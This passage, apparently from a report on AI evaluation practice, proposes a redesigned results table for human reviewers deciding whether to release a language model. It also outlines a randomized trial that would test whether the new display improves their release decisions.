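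Reviewers would probably stop noticing a general warning that looked the same on the dashboard for every release. A specific warning, such as "no test here covers long conversations", at least gives them something to ask about.

### A redesigned release table

These results and those on evidence without verdicts suggest a different display for the invented candidate. The reviewer would first read transcripts from models labeled A and B, including a random sample and, separately, all the harmful replies. After writing a provisional recommendation, the reviewer would open this table.

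| Result | Candidate | Incumbent | Difference, with 95% interval | Release limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 80 more (18 to 142 more) | None |
| Harmful replies | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) | 6 more (4 fewer to 16 more) | 20 of 2,000 (1%) |
| Safe replies | 1,984 of 2,000 (99.2%) | 1,990 of 2,000 (99.5%) | 6 fewer (16 fewer to 4 more) | 1,980 of 2,000 (99%) |

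The table has no colors or "passed" badge, so that it doesn't show reviewers a verdict. A 50-dot plot of the change in harmful replies could go below it.

The evidence for each part of this design varies a lot.

| Element | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Counts beside percentages | Tested elsewhere | Counts made laypeople respond to an AI's confidence but didn't stop them from following its mistakes |
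| Harmful and safe replies together | Untested | Experiments compared one frame with the other |
| Incumbent beside candidate | Tested elsewhere | Students gave unfamiliar measures more weight when they could compare two products |
| Limit beside the incumbent's score | Untested | Prospect theory doesn't predict which one readers will use as a reference point |
| Interval on the difference | Tested elsewhere, in other forms | Written probabilities helped bus riders in some versions but not others |
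| 50-dot plot | Tested elsewhere | Improved bus riders' decisions by about 5 points, with practice and feedback |
| Transcripts without totals | Tested with AI raters, as quotations without verdicts | Helped newer raters, but not raters with more practice |
| Provisional recommendation first | Tested elsewhere | Reduced over-reliance without removing it |
| Names hidden during reading | Untested | Indirect evidence from students who read a flattering description |

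Combining these elements could also cause problems that none of them causes alone. For example, the table repeats the safety result in two rows, which might make safety seem twice as important as preference. Requiring reviewers to justify their recommendation, or having outsiders check the tests, might improve the decision more than any change to the layout.

### A trial with release reviewers

To find out, someone would have to randomly assign release reviewers to different displays of the same results. They could do this without interfering with a real launch.

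The organizers would first assemble about 60 models, including some that companies had decided not to release, since released models alone would leave out many of the worst ones. They would gather ordinary pre-release test results for each model, then measure its behavior on a much larger set of real users' prompts. Those later measurements would serve as the answer key, which reviewers would never see. Some of the models should have flaws that the ordinary tests miss, as the GPT-4o update did.

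Fifty reviewers from several companies and public institutes would each judge 12 models chosen at random, six with a typical dashboard and six with the redesigned one. Both displays would link to the same complete file of results and transcripts, and only the opening pages and the order of reading would differ. If the files differed too, reviewers might make better decisions with the new display only because it contained more information.

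This would produce 300 recommendations per display. If they were all independent, that would give the trial about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% correct. They wouldn't be, because each reviewer judges several models and several reviewers judge each model, so the real chance would probably be lower. The trial should measure:

- **The cost of wrong recommendations.** The organizers decide beforehand how much worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful delay, for example five times, and add up the costs under each display.
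- **The accuracy of forecasts.** Reviewers estimate the chance that a model's harmful rate in use will exceed the limit. The error is the squared difference between this estimate and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. A forecast of 22% scores 0.05 if the model stays within the limit and 0.61 if it doesn't, and lower is better.
- **Sensitivity to wording.** The typical dashboard describes safety results as "harmful" for half of the reviewers and "safe" for the rest. The difference in how often they recommend release is the framing effect.
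- **Requests for evidence.** The software records how often reviewers open the full file or ask for another test, and how long they take.

The forecasts would help explain any change in recommendations. If the new display improved forecasts but not recommendations, reviewers would understand the risk better without acting on it, and the company might need to change its launch rules. If recommendations changed but forecasts did not, the display would have changed how acceptable reviewers found the risk rather than how large they thought it was.

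The organizers should repeat the trial after about three months with the same reviewers and new models. Practice can remove a display's benefit, as it did with quotations, or create one, as it did with dot plots, so the first results could overstate or understate a display's lasting benefit.
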